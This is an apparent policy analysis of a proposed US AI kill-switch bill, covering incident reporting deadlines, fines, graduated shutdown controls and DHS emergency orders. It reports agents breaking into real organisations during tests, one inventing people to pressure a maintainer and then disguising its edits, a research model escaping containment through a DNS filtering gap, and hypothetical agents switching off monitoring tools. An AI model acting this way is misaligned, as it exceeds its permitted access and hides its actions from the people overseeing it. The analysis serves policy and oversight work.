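These tests fit the definition of red-teaming even less well than OpenAI's did, because the environment was open to the internet from the beginning, so Anthropic would have to rely on "other structured testing". Anthropic would have a better argument than OpenAI that no loss of control occurred, because the models had instructions to attack a target, the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and Anthropic found that no model had departed from its assigned exercise or hidden its actions. On the strict reading, those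 facts would mean that no loss of control occurred. On the broader reading, deleting a real company's records might still count as acting against instructions in a high-stakes context, if an exercise that Anthropic described as a simulation implied an instruction to leave real companies alone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In October, AISI published a follow-up examining why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

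AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. That weakens the argument that the environment stopped being controlled partway through, though an environment connected to the whole internet is also hard to call controlled. When people publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This was concealment in the everyday sense, but from people rather than from a monitoring mechanism. If the incident did count, Anthropic, not AISI, would have to report it as the covered entity once it learned what had happened.

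These break-ins and attempted attacks all occurred during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, using agents with fewer safeguards than the models sold to the public. LawAI adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during testing. AISI warns that harm may come from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from misuse of public models. If the exclusion is read broadly, the bill would not cover most of the best-documented incidents of 2026.

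### What the definition leaves out

Discovering that a model has a dangerous capability is not a covered incident. A developer that learned its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have nothing to report under the bill until one of the four listed events occurred. Neither of the two episodes that the sponsors cite clearly meets the bill's definition. One was the export controls on Anthropic's models. Roll Call quotes Anthropic as saying that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a finding is not one of the four events, so DHS could not have used its emergency power, and the government would still have had to rely on export law.

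The Act only partly covers near misses. A model's failed attempt to evade a shutdown can count as an incident, because interference doesn't have to cause harm to count. But if a system mistakenly gives a hospital the wrong drug doses and a nurse notices in time, the error isn't reportable. It still wouldn't be reportable if nine people died, unless it also involved concealment or loss of control.

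The bill also does not count theft of model weights by people, such as a foreign intelligence service or a departing employee. It does cover a system that gains access to its own weights. Leaving out human theft is strange for a bill about keeping control, because a thief could run the model beyond the reach of any shutdown mechanism. According to the LessWrong post, the FRONTIER Act treats unauthorized access to weights as a reportable event.

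Deliberate misuse by customers has no category of its own. If someone used a covered model to attack a power company, the harm category could apply because the developer did not intend the conduct, but only if the attack caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Below that threshold, it is unclear whether the attack would count. Read literally, the loss-of-control definition could cover a model that carried out a criminal's instructions, because neither the developer nor the operator intended the criminal's goal. DHS would probably reject that reading, since it would classify much ordinary misuse as loss of control, which doesn't fit the term well. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* dates to late June, has a broader list of reportable activity.

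## The incident report and its 15-day deadline

The reporting duty is a single clause in the draft before the U.S. Congress. A company has 15 days, including weekends, from when it "becomes aware" of a covered incident to report it, so a report about something that happened last year could still be on time.

The bill sets no procedure for DHS to follow after it receives a report. DHS could subpoena documents and testimony, open an investigation or issue an emergency order. It could also do nothing, because no provision requires it to acknowledge or follow up on a report.

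### When a company becomes aware

The bill does not define "aware". A company might become aware when its monitoring software raises an alert, when an engineer reads it, or when its lawyers conclude that the event is a covered incident, and these moments could be weeks apart.

Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the 15 days would probably start even if no executive had heard about the incident. Courts are less consistent about whether to combine partial knowledge held by different employees. The bill omits the common legal phrase "or should have known", which suggests that only actual knowledge counts, not what a careful company would have discovered.

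Leaving aside the exclusion for testing, OpenAI's breach shows how much the deadline could vary. If the monitoring alert of 27 June made the company aware, a report was due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. If OpenAI became aware only on 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, the report was due on 4 August. The deadline also depends on whether these events were one incident or several. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the question of when an incident begins and ends among the field's unsolved problems.

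The deadline is even harder to apply when harm builds slowly. If people die one at a time, the 15 days for the harm category start only when the company learns of the tenth death, and even then it may reasonably doubt that its system caused the deaths.

Because the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, it also favours companies that do not look very hard for incidents. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs before reporting that its models had broken into three organizations' systems. The bill would not require such a search, and each discovery would start a new deadline. Automated monitoring is not enough by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), which found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

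DHS could define awareness in its rules. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, available from the Future of Life Institute, also starts the reporting period when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible, and DHS could sensibly copy that. A rule requiring companies to monitor their systems would have a weaker legal basis, since the clause covers only reports.

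### What the report contains and where it goes

DHS would have to set the report's contents by rule. Sidhu and colleagues propose that a company should have to include in its first report only what it can reasonably provide: which system was involved, how people were using it, what kind of harm occurred and roughly how much, and the suspected cause. The company would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports, linked to the first by an identification number, could add technical detail and a full account of causes. The European Commission has had a template for incident reports on general-purpose AI since November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

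DHS should also ask whether the danger is continuing and when the company became aware of the incident, because without that date it could not tell whether a report was late. The department could let companies combine similar incidents in one report, as the EU code does, to limit the number of reports about minor losses of control.

The bill does not mention updating a report after it is filed. A company that files on day 15 with half the facts has met the requirement, even if it learns the next day that the damage was ten times worse than it reported. DHS could subpoena the missing facts, but it would first have to suspect that the report was incomplete.

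No provision requires DHS to share reports with other agencies. Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who would presumably see a report then. The FBI, or a regulator of banks or hospitals, might never see one.

DHS would not have to publish anything either, not even a yearly count. It would have to report to Congress after an emergency order, but it could leave incidents that led to no order undisclosed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national reporting systems partly on whether they have an official channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, and formal arrangements for sharing information or notifying the public. The bill would create the channel and the duty and cover some near misses, but it would leave information sharing and public notice to the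 department's discretion.

### Speed, accuracy and the EU's deadlines

A single report at 15 days comes late in an emergency. A government that may have to stop a dangerous system needs to hear within hours or days, even though the company will know little by then and may be wrong. The report also comes early for a proper explanation of why the system failed, because that requires an investigation, which can take months.

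The usual remedy is to report in stages. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine safety-critical industries and suggests that companies be required to file a notice shortly after discovering a severe incident and amend it as they investigate.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, used ten cases to test criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. They argue that some events should be escalated at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, including a model's help with a biological or chemical weapon and a developer's loss of control. In such cases there is little time to intervene, the harm is likely to be severe and irreversible, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. They criticize the EU's AI Act and California's law for mostly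 requiring reports only after harm has occurred. Lieu and Moran's bill is better in this respect, since three of its four categories require no harm. But it loses much of that advantage by giving a company that knows of a loss of control 15 days to tell anyone.

The EU code sets its deadlines by the severity of the incident and counts them from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The table compares these deadlines with the bill's treatment of similar events.

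| What the model led to | First report under the EU code | Under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the system defied instructions or the damage reached $100 million |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days if the system took its own weights; no report if a person stole them |
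| A death | 10 days | 15 days, but normally only after ten deaths |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if there was also concealment, loss of control or $100 million in damage |

The first report to the EU can omit the root cause. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

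A five-day limit running from OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have required a report by 2 July, nine days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A regulator might not have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff saw no need to stop the test.

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They may also comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover, according to The Next Web. The EU has since postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.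 That delay does not apply to general-purpose models.

An early report from OpenAI, about agents that had taken over a German wiki, exposed a gap in the European scheme. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* could not establish which deadline applied. None of the code's time limits obviously fitted, because the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The EU duty also applies only once a model is on the market, so it may not cover unreleased models.

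The bill would count a hijacked wiki as a loss of control if the hijacking happened outside testing, but it gives every incident the same 15-day deadline. Combining the bill's triggers with the EU's deadlines would be better than either scheme alone.

DHS might be able to require earlier reports by rule, since a report filed within two days also meets a deadline of "not later than" 15 days. A company could argue that Congress chose 15 days and gave the department no power to shorten the deadline. Since 2024, courts have decided such questions themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so it would be much safer for Congress to give DHS express power to set earlier deadlines.

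### Confidentiality

Nonpublic information that a company submits would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records. It would also be exempt from state, local and tribal records laws, which would matter if DHS passed a report to a state regulator. DHS could withhold a report without having to show that each passage contained a trade secret.

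The protection applies to requests for government records, not to lawsuits, so someone injured in an incident could still ask a court to order the company to hand over its copy of the report. Congress could also demand the report.

The bill does not forbid DHS to publish lessons from the reports, although other federal law restricts the release of trade secrets. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the US National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database as a detailed public record built on investigations by specialist teams, and contrasts it with AI incident databases, which have no such investigators. If DHS published nothing, it might learn that one company's shutdown mechanism had failed while a competitor with the same flaw remained unaware. Publishing summaries without company names would partly solve this problem.

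### Fines and the 30-day correction period

A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million for each day of the violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, DHS must consider the gravity of the violation, how far the company was to blame, its record, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it voluntarily disclosed the violation. The bill sets no minimum fine and no formula for calculating the amount.

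The credit for voluntary disclosure applies only to admitting a violation, such as a missed deadline. Reporting an incident does not qualify, because having an incident is not in itself a violation. A company that volunteered a near miss it had no duty to report would gain nothing from this provision.

The drafting also leaves a small gap. The fines apply to a company that "has violated this section", but the duty to report would be in a DHS rule. A court would probably treat a breach of the rule as a breach of the section, because otherwise the $2 million fine would apply to very little. Adding "or a rule issued under it" would close the gap.

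Under the correction period, a "de minimis" violation, meaning one too trivial to matter, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The same applies to a "technical defect" that results in a violation.

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its coding agent has switched off a monitoring tool on a customer's network. The report is due on 16 March, but the company files it ten days late, on 26 March. The maximum fine is $20 million, which is 4% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.08% for one with annual revenue of $25 billion.

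The company filed well within the correction period. It could not have discovered a missed deadline before 17 March, so it had until at least 16 April to correct it. Filing is the only way to correct a missing report, and the provision seems designed to encourage that, though DHS might argue that a late filing does not correct a missed deadline.

The company would still have to show that the violation was de minimis, and whether it was should depend on the incident. If the company restored the monitoring tool the same day and nobody lost anything, DHS might reasonably overlook a first offence. If the agent was still switching off other customers' tools on 24 March, DHS lost ten days in which it could have acted. Ten days is also two-thirds of the time allowed, so DHS should usually reject the excuse. Accepting it routinely would turn the 15-day deadline into one of about 45 days.

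"Technical defect" might be a better defence, because the bill doesn't limit how serious the resulting violation can be. If a software fault kept the alert from the staff who file reports, the company could blame the defect for the delay, however serious the consequences. DHS would answer that the phrase means slips such as a missing attachment. The company's reading would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed because of a bug, as long as the company fixed the bug within 30 days, which the sponsors can hardly have intended.

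### Penalties and candour

Fines give a company a reason to report only if it expects DHS to find out anyway. Filing also carries risks, and the bill does little to reduce them apart from exempting reports from records requests. DHS can issue an emergency order once it determines that a covered incident has occurred, and a report is close to a signed statement that one has. The department could also investigate the company based on the report, pass the report to prosecutors, or seek fines for other violations it revealed.

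A cautious lawyer would therefore read the definition of an incident narrowly, and the definition is loose enough to allow it. Wei and Heim describe a similar loophole in state data-breach laws. Where those laws exempted encrypted data, companies didn't disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

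Daily fines can also discourage a company from coming forward late. A company that decided after 200 days that an event had been reportable might face up to $400 million in fines, with no fixed discount for coming forward.

Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems that help an industry learn and systems that hold companies to account. They found few designed to do both, because the threat of punishment discourages the frank reports that learning requires. The bill gives both jobs to CISA, which would collect the reports and impose the fines.

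Aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Pilots and other staff can also report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

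A law can also require incident reports while protecting the people who make them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting mandatory but remove names and protect reporters from punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) also draws on aviation, and favours separating AI incident reporting from liability and having an independent body investigate.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI companies would respond as pilots have. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied the NASA model, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim add that competition between AI developers may discourage voluntary sharing, and that the industry has almost none of the labour unions that help run some of the FAA's other programs. Removing names from reports would also achieve little, because the bill covers perhaps half a dozen companies and anyone in the business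 could guess which one had filed.

Accountability also has benefits. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because it deterred careless practices. Full immunity for anything a company reported would lose this benefit.

A narrower protection would keep most of the deterrent. Congress could bar the use of the report as evidence in a penalty case or a private lawsuit, but still let investigators establish the same facts from logs and witnesses. The EU code provides only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether even that will hold in practice. DHS could promise restraint in its enforcement policy, but it could not bind a court hearing a victim's claim, so this protection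 would have to be in the statute.

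## Graduated responses, from slowing a system to shutting it down

To contain an incident, the draft before the U.S. Congress relies on controls that the company itself operates. The rules would have to require four of these controls, while DHS would only have to consider requiring the others.

| Measure | Status in the bill | What the company changes | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Required | Cancels credentials or blocks matching requests | The customers concerned |
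| End user access | Required | Closes the service to customers | All customers, but not the company's staff |
| Stop inference | Required | Stops the model from producing outputs | Everyone |
| Shut down | Required | Removes the model from its servers or cuts their power | Everyone, probably for longer |
| Throttle | DHS must consider | Lowers limits on speed, users or computing power | Everyone, in part |
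| Disable or restrict a capability | DHS must consider | Switches off tools or filters outputs | Customers who need that capability |
| Suspend the whole system | DHS must consider | Takes the model out of service for a time | Everyone, temporarily |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or earlier version | DHS must consider | Sends requests to another system | Nobody, if the substitute is good enough |

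### What the required controls leave out

The four required controls all cut off service completely, but they differ in whom they cut off, from a single account to everyone. Most of the optional measures would instead leave customers with a slower or more limited service.

Suspending a pattern of use is the closest option to a middle course between slowing a system and shutting it down. For example, a company could block every session in which an agent asks for an administrator's password and leave other sessions running. Either the company or the Secretary can identify the pattern, and the risk it poses can be a covered incident, a breach of the law, or a breach of the company's terms of service.

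The bill does not define "stop inference", "suspend" or "shut down". A model that sits idle on its servers has stopped inference, but it could start again in seconds, so shutting down presumably means something more. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) similarly complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals in general leave unclear what the switch would turn off.

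The Act also sets no time limit. A company that needed two days to switch off a model would arguably still have the "technical capability" to do it. DHS could fix this by setting a maximum time for each control in its rules.

The bill does not require a written plan, a drill or a test. DHS could investigate a company's controls at any time, but the only inspection it must carry out comes after a company has confirmed that it obeyed an emergency order. A shutdown mechanism could therefore get its first full trial in a real emergency. DHS could probably require regular drills by rule, because it would have a good argument that a company does not "maintain" a mechanism it never tests.

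CISA's voluntary standards would cover only shutdown, not the milder measures. Following them could still count as a good-faith effort if DHS later fined a company for breaking the rules. DHS could also make parts of the standards binding through its yearly rulemaking.

### Origin of the framework

The bill's term "deployment corrections" is also the title of a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. In it, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, so developers should prepare ways to restrict a model that people are already using. Tests cannot cover every application, and a deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it ends. Users may also make a model more capable after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools.

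The paper sorts the possible restrictions into five groups:

- restrictions on particular users, including lists of people who keep access when others lose it
- limits on how often people or software can use the model
- restrictions on capabilities or features
- restrictions on what people may use the model for
- shutdown

A developer can combine these responses to suit the threat. Filtering outputs might work best against dangerous biological designs, while limiting the number of outputs would slow the production of misinformation.

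O'Brien and colleagues place these tools in a four-stage process adapted from guidance on computer security incidents by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In the preparation stage, the developer identifies likely threats, sets thresholds for action, writes a response plan that assigns responsibilities, and arranges substitutes for customers to use. The developer then monitors the model, restricts it when necessary and, after an incident, restores service and looks for the root cause. They recommend putting one team in charge, modelled on the security operations centers that watch company networks around the clock.

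One of the paper's two invented cases shows how a partial restriction might work. A company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that political opponents of a small country's government are using these agents to destabilize it. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It lifts the restored limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other protections.

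The bill's drafters seem likely to have known this paper or related research, directly or through someone who advised them. The bill and the paper use the same uncommon term, arrange measures from throttling to shutdown, and include substitutes for customers who depend on the model. But no public statement confirms a connection, and the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu does not mention the paper or list IAPS as a supporter. The drafters could also have found the term in later work, such as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the 2023 paper.

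If so, they took the list of tools but left out most of the process. The 2024 paper argues that developers need thresholds for using deployment corrections, and continuous logging and monitoring. The bill neither requires these nor lists them for DHS to consider, although it suggests matching each measure to the severity and immediacy of the risk.

### How each measure works

A customer's request to a hosted model first reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's credentials and usage limits. It then goes to the servers that hold the model weights. When the model works as an agent, its output may be a command, such as one to open a file. Separate software carries out the command and sends the result back to the model as a new request. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task, and the company can intervene at every step.

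To throttle a model, the company lowers the limits at the gateway or gives the model fewer chips. A new gateway limit normally takes effect within seconds or minutes. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on prompts, end users, applications built on a model and the model's calls to other software. Throttling mainly gives people more time to respond, since an agent running at a tenth of its normal speed needs two and a half hours for 15 minutes' work. Throttling is a weak defence against harm that takes only a few steps, such as deleting a database.

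Reducing the computing power for one model may not reduce a company's overall AI activity. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI moved it into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models received more chips, which offset about 85% of the decline. A DHS rule on computing power would need to specify whether a company could give the freed chips to another powerful model.

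Suspending an account disrupts the fewest people. The company cancels a login, or the key that a customer's software uses to reach the model, and can issue a new one later. This fails if the person responsible has other accounts or steals someone else's. It can also be too broad, because a software company may serve a million people through a single key, and cancelling it would cut off all of them. Finding the person responsible would require the software company to share information about its users.

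A company can quickly disable a capability that depends on a separate tool. It can switch off web browsing or code execution for every agent at once and leave the model able to answer questions. It can also filter out dangerous outputs quickly if it has already built the filter. Training a capability out of the model takes much longer and may not succeed, because one common method only steers a model away from dangerous outputs, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. An agent may also find another way to do what the disabled tool did, as OpenAI's agents did in May when they reached the internet through an internal package service.

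Ending user access does not necessarily stop the model, which can keep running for the company's staff and researchers. Ending access would not have helped against the Hugging Face breach, because the agents responsible were OpenAI's own. Stopping inference would have worked, because it halts internal agents too. It also interrupts reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, but not necessarily other kinds of training.

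Stopping a model does not stop everything it has started. If an agent has installed a program on someone else's server, the program keeps running, and any passwords the agent has published stay public. The company has to track these down, often with help from the people whose systems the agent entered.

For O'Brien and colleagues, a developer's shutdown options include withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the hardware, destroying the model and its data, and barring its return until independent reviewers approve. Cutting the power can also stop other models that share the hardware, and it erases the servers' working memory, which investigators may need. Destroying the model is irreversible, and doing so after an emergency order would break the bill's requirement to preserve the weights.

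An earlier version is often the most convenient substitute, because customers' software already works with something similar. Redirecting requests takes minutes if the older model is still running, but far longer if the company has reassigned its chips. The older version may also have the same fault. Where that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company may need to withdraw previous versions too.

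Most of these measures are technically easy to reverse, but it is harder to know when reversing them is safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access only after it had turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training and begun monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. The bill sets no conditions for lifting a restriction that a company imposed on itself.

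### OpenAI's halt system and the September pause

*Control Room* describes the central system OpenAI now uses to track all its research work in which a model produces outputs, including training and evaluation. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

The Chinese outlet Phoenix News (凤凰网) explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for an output, the inference software checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software relies on a temporary store of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

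If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference software refuses all requests until the system is working again, so an agent cannot escape control by disabling it. This is a sensible design for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. In a public product, a fault in the control system could cut off every customer, including hospitals, so DHS should be careful about requiring this design everywhere.

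The 35-second figure applies only to research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline, so the figure does not show how quickly the company could stop the hosted products that the bill mainly concerns.

It also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

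If a 35-second halt had begun when the person acknowledged the alert, the model would have run for less than 19 minutes after the escape, instead of up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. The failure is also the best evidence for requiring drills. OpenAI had already suffered the Hugging Face breach and had strong reason to make its shutdown work. Yet it might well have met the bill's requirement that day, because staff could stop the model and eventually did.

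Five days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a new run with improvements to the model's alignment.

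OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. DHS could reasonably copy this rule, which settles in advance what to do when staff are unsure whether an alert is real.

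OpenAI also appears to have an incident response plan, which the bill does not require. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how the plan covers assessing, containing, investigating and reporting an incident. OpenAI reviews the wider framework at least once a year. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Requiring a written plan would therefore probably be a small burden on OpenAI, and would make the plan harder for the company to drop later.

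### Harm to services that depend on the model

O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths or large economic losses. Customers also become more dependent on a model over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on either. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that had been on sale for a year, especially if customers might leave for a less cautious competitor.

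When DHS writes the rules, it must consider the risk that these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill does not require companies to find out which customers run that infrastructure, and many of those customers may use a model through another firm's software. A company that does not know a hospital uses its model cannot warn the hospital or keep its access open.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend warning customers in contracts that their access may be restricted. They also propose approving safety-critical customers in advance, so that they can keep access when others lose it. But in the paper's other invented case, a company facing a wave of attacks decides not to keep its approved customers online, because the attackers could break into those accounts and continue from there.

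Moving an operation to a backup is mostly the customer's job. An AI company can offer an older model and redirect requests to it, but an electricity supplier has to check that its own systems work with the substitute, or train staff to manage without one. The bill would not bind the supplier. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a second model ready to take over immediately. A competitor's model would offer better protection than an older version from the same company, since one shutdown could cover both versions. But if thousands of businesses switched at once, the competitor might not have enough computing power to serve them.

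### Copies that the company does not control

All these measures depend on controlling the computers that run the model. Control Room can stop a job because OpenAI's inference software checks for permission before it produces an output. A copy of the model running on someone else's software would not make this check.

O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to models that people reach through an interface the developer or another supplier controls, because they considered the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights or a model copies itself to an outside server. A copy held by a cloud partner is easier to deal with if contracts or technical arrangements let the developer stop it quickly.

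Once a copy is out of reach, the remaining options are to cut off the computing power it uses or to ask hosting companies to remove it. The largest models need several advanced chips to run, which narrows the search, but these chips are easy to rent and some are abroad.

A leaked model can also force a company to shut down a different one. In the case where the company rejects an approved list, someone leaks the weights of another developer's model. People use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the company's safety filters faster than the company can repair them. The company's model begins giving out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The company withdraws its model completely because it can control that model but not the leaked one.

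### An example of escalation

Suppose a company sells an agent that maintains business computer networks. It has 4,000 customers, one of which is a regional electricity supplier.

- **9:00.** Monitoring software detects that an agent at one customer has used a password it found in a file to open a server outside its task. The harm is small and seems limited to one customer, so the company suspends that account.
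- **9:20.** Logs show the same behavior at 12 other customers, each time after a task had stalled. The fault is in the agent, and suspending accounts one by one will not fix it. The company blocks all agents from using stored passwords and slows them to a tenth of their normal speed.
- **9:50.** An agent has entered the network of a business that is not a customer and switched off a monitoring tool there. The company stops inference on the model and moves most customers to the previous version. The electricity supplier's staff take over by hand, using a procedure they have practised.
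- **10:30.** The previous version starts doing the same thing. The company shuts down both versions, including for its own staff, and begins looking for programs that the agents left on other systems.

The company would probably have a covered incident by 9:50, and it would have 15 days to report it. The response would be over long before that deadline, so the outcome would depend on what the company had built and practised beforehand.

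With only the four required controls, the company would face a difficult decision at 9:20. It could block the password requests as a pattern of use if it had software that recognized them. Otherwise it would have to choose between leaving all the agents running at full speed and cutting off 4,000 customers over a fault that had done little damage so far, and many companies would wait. The main argument for making the milder measures compulsory is that a company is more likely to act early if doing so causes little disruption.

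The same example also shows that a company with a mild option may keep using it for too long. Between 9:20 and 9:50, the slowed agents did only three minutes' worth of normal work, but one of them still broke into an outsider's network. A written threshold would help, such as a rule that the company stops inference as soon as agents at several customers have entered systems outside their tasks. Under that rule, the company would have stopped the agents at 9:20.

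## Emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security

Under the draft before the U.S. Congress, DHS could order a company to do more if it reacts to an incident too slowly or too mildly. The government would have no switch of its own, so it would depend on the company to use its controls. It could fine a company that refused.

### Issuing an order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Commerce has a center that tests advanced AI models, and the intelligence agencies might know whether a foreign government was involved in the incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue the order even if both officials oppose it.

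The Secretary must also determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill sets no standard of proof for this, and it does not require DHS to hear from the company, obtain a technical assessment or give written reasons. DHS would be wise to do all three where time allows, because federal courts often overturn agency decisions that lack evidence or a reasoned explanation.

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It "may include" any of the four required controls, which suggests that DHS could also order milder measures such as throttling. In the August op-ed, Lieu described the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The Act's text is looser, since a shutdown could be proportionate even if DHS had tried nothing milder.

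Proportionality could also limit DHS more than the sponsors intend. Suppose an agent at one customer harmlessly edits a settings file. The company then finds that the same fault could let agents at 50 hospitals switch off patient alarms. The company could argue that the incident is only the edited file, so DHS may respond only to that. DHS would reply that the "nature" of an incident includes the fault behind it. DHS has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by mentioning the risk of further harm in the text.

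### Evidence, notice and audit

After receiving an order, the company must do three more things "as soon as practicable":

- preserve the system's model weights and telemetry
- notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them
- confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order

Investigators can use the weights to run the same model again and try to reproduce what it did. The telemetry shows what it did the first time, but some of it may be gone before the duty to preserve it begins. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days' retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model. If a company deletes such data after 30 days, learns of an incident 20 days after it happened and reports it on the last permitted day, DHS would first hear about the incident on day 35, after the data had been deleted. Starting the duty when the company becomes aware of the incident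 would largely solve this.

The bill also doesn't specify how long or how securely the company must keep the evidence. The preserved weights are a working copy of a system that DHS may have just judged too dangerous to run, so a thief would have good reason to want them.

The duty to notify users would make an order hard to keep secret. Notice may not reach everyone, because a company that sells its model through other firms' software often doesn't know who uses those firms' products.

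Once the company confirms that it has obeyed the order, CISA must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review, but there is no deadline for doing so. Verification is mandatory only after a confirmation, so if a company never confirmed, any investigation would be at DHS's discretion.

DHS must send Congress a report that names the company and covers both the finding behind the order and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report either, and does not require DHS to publish it or to tell Congress when the order ends.

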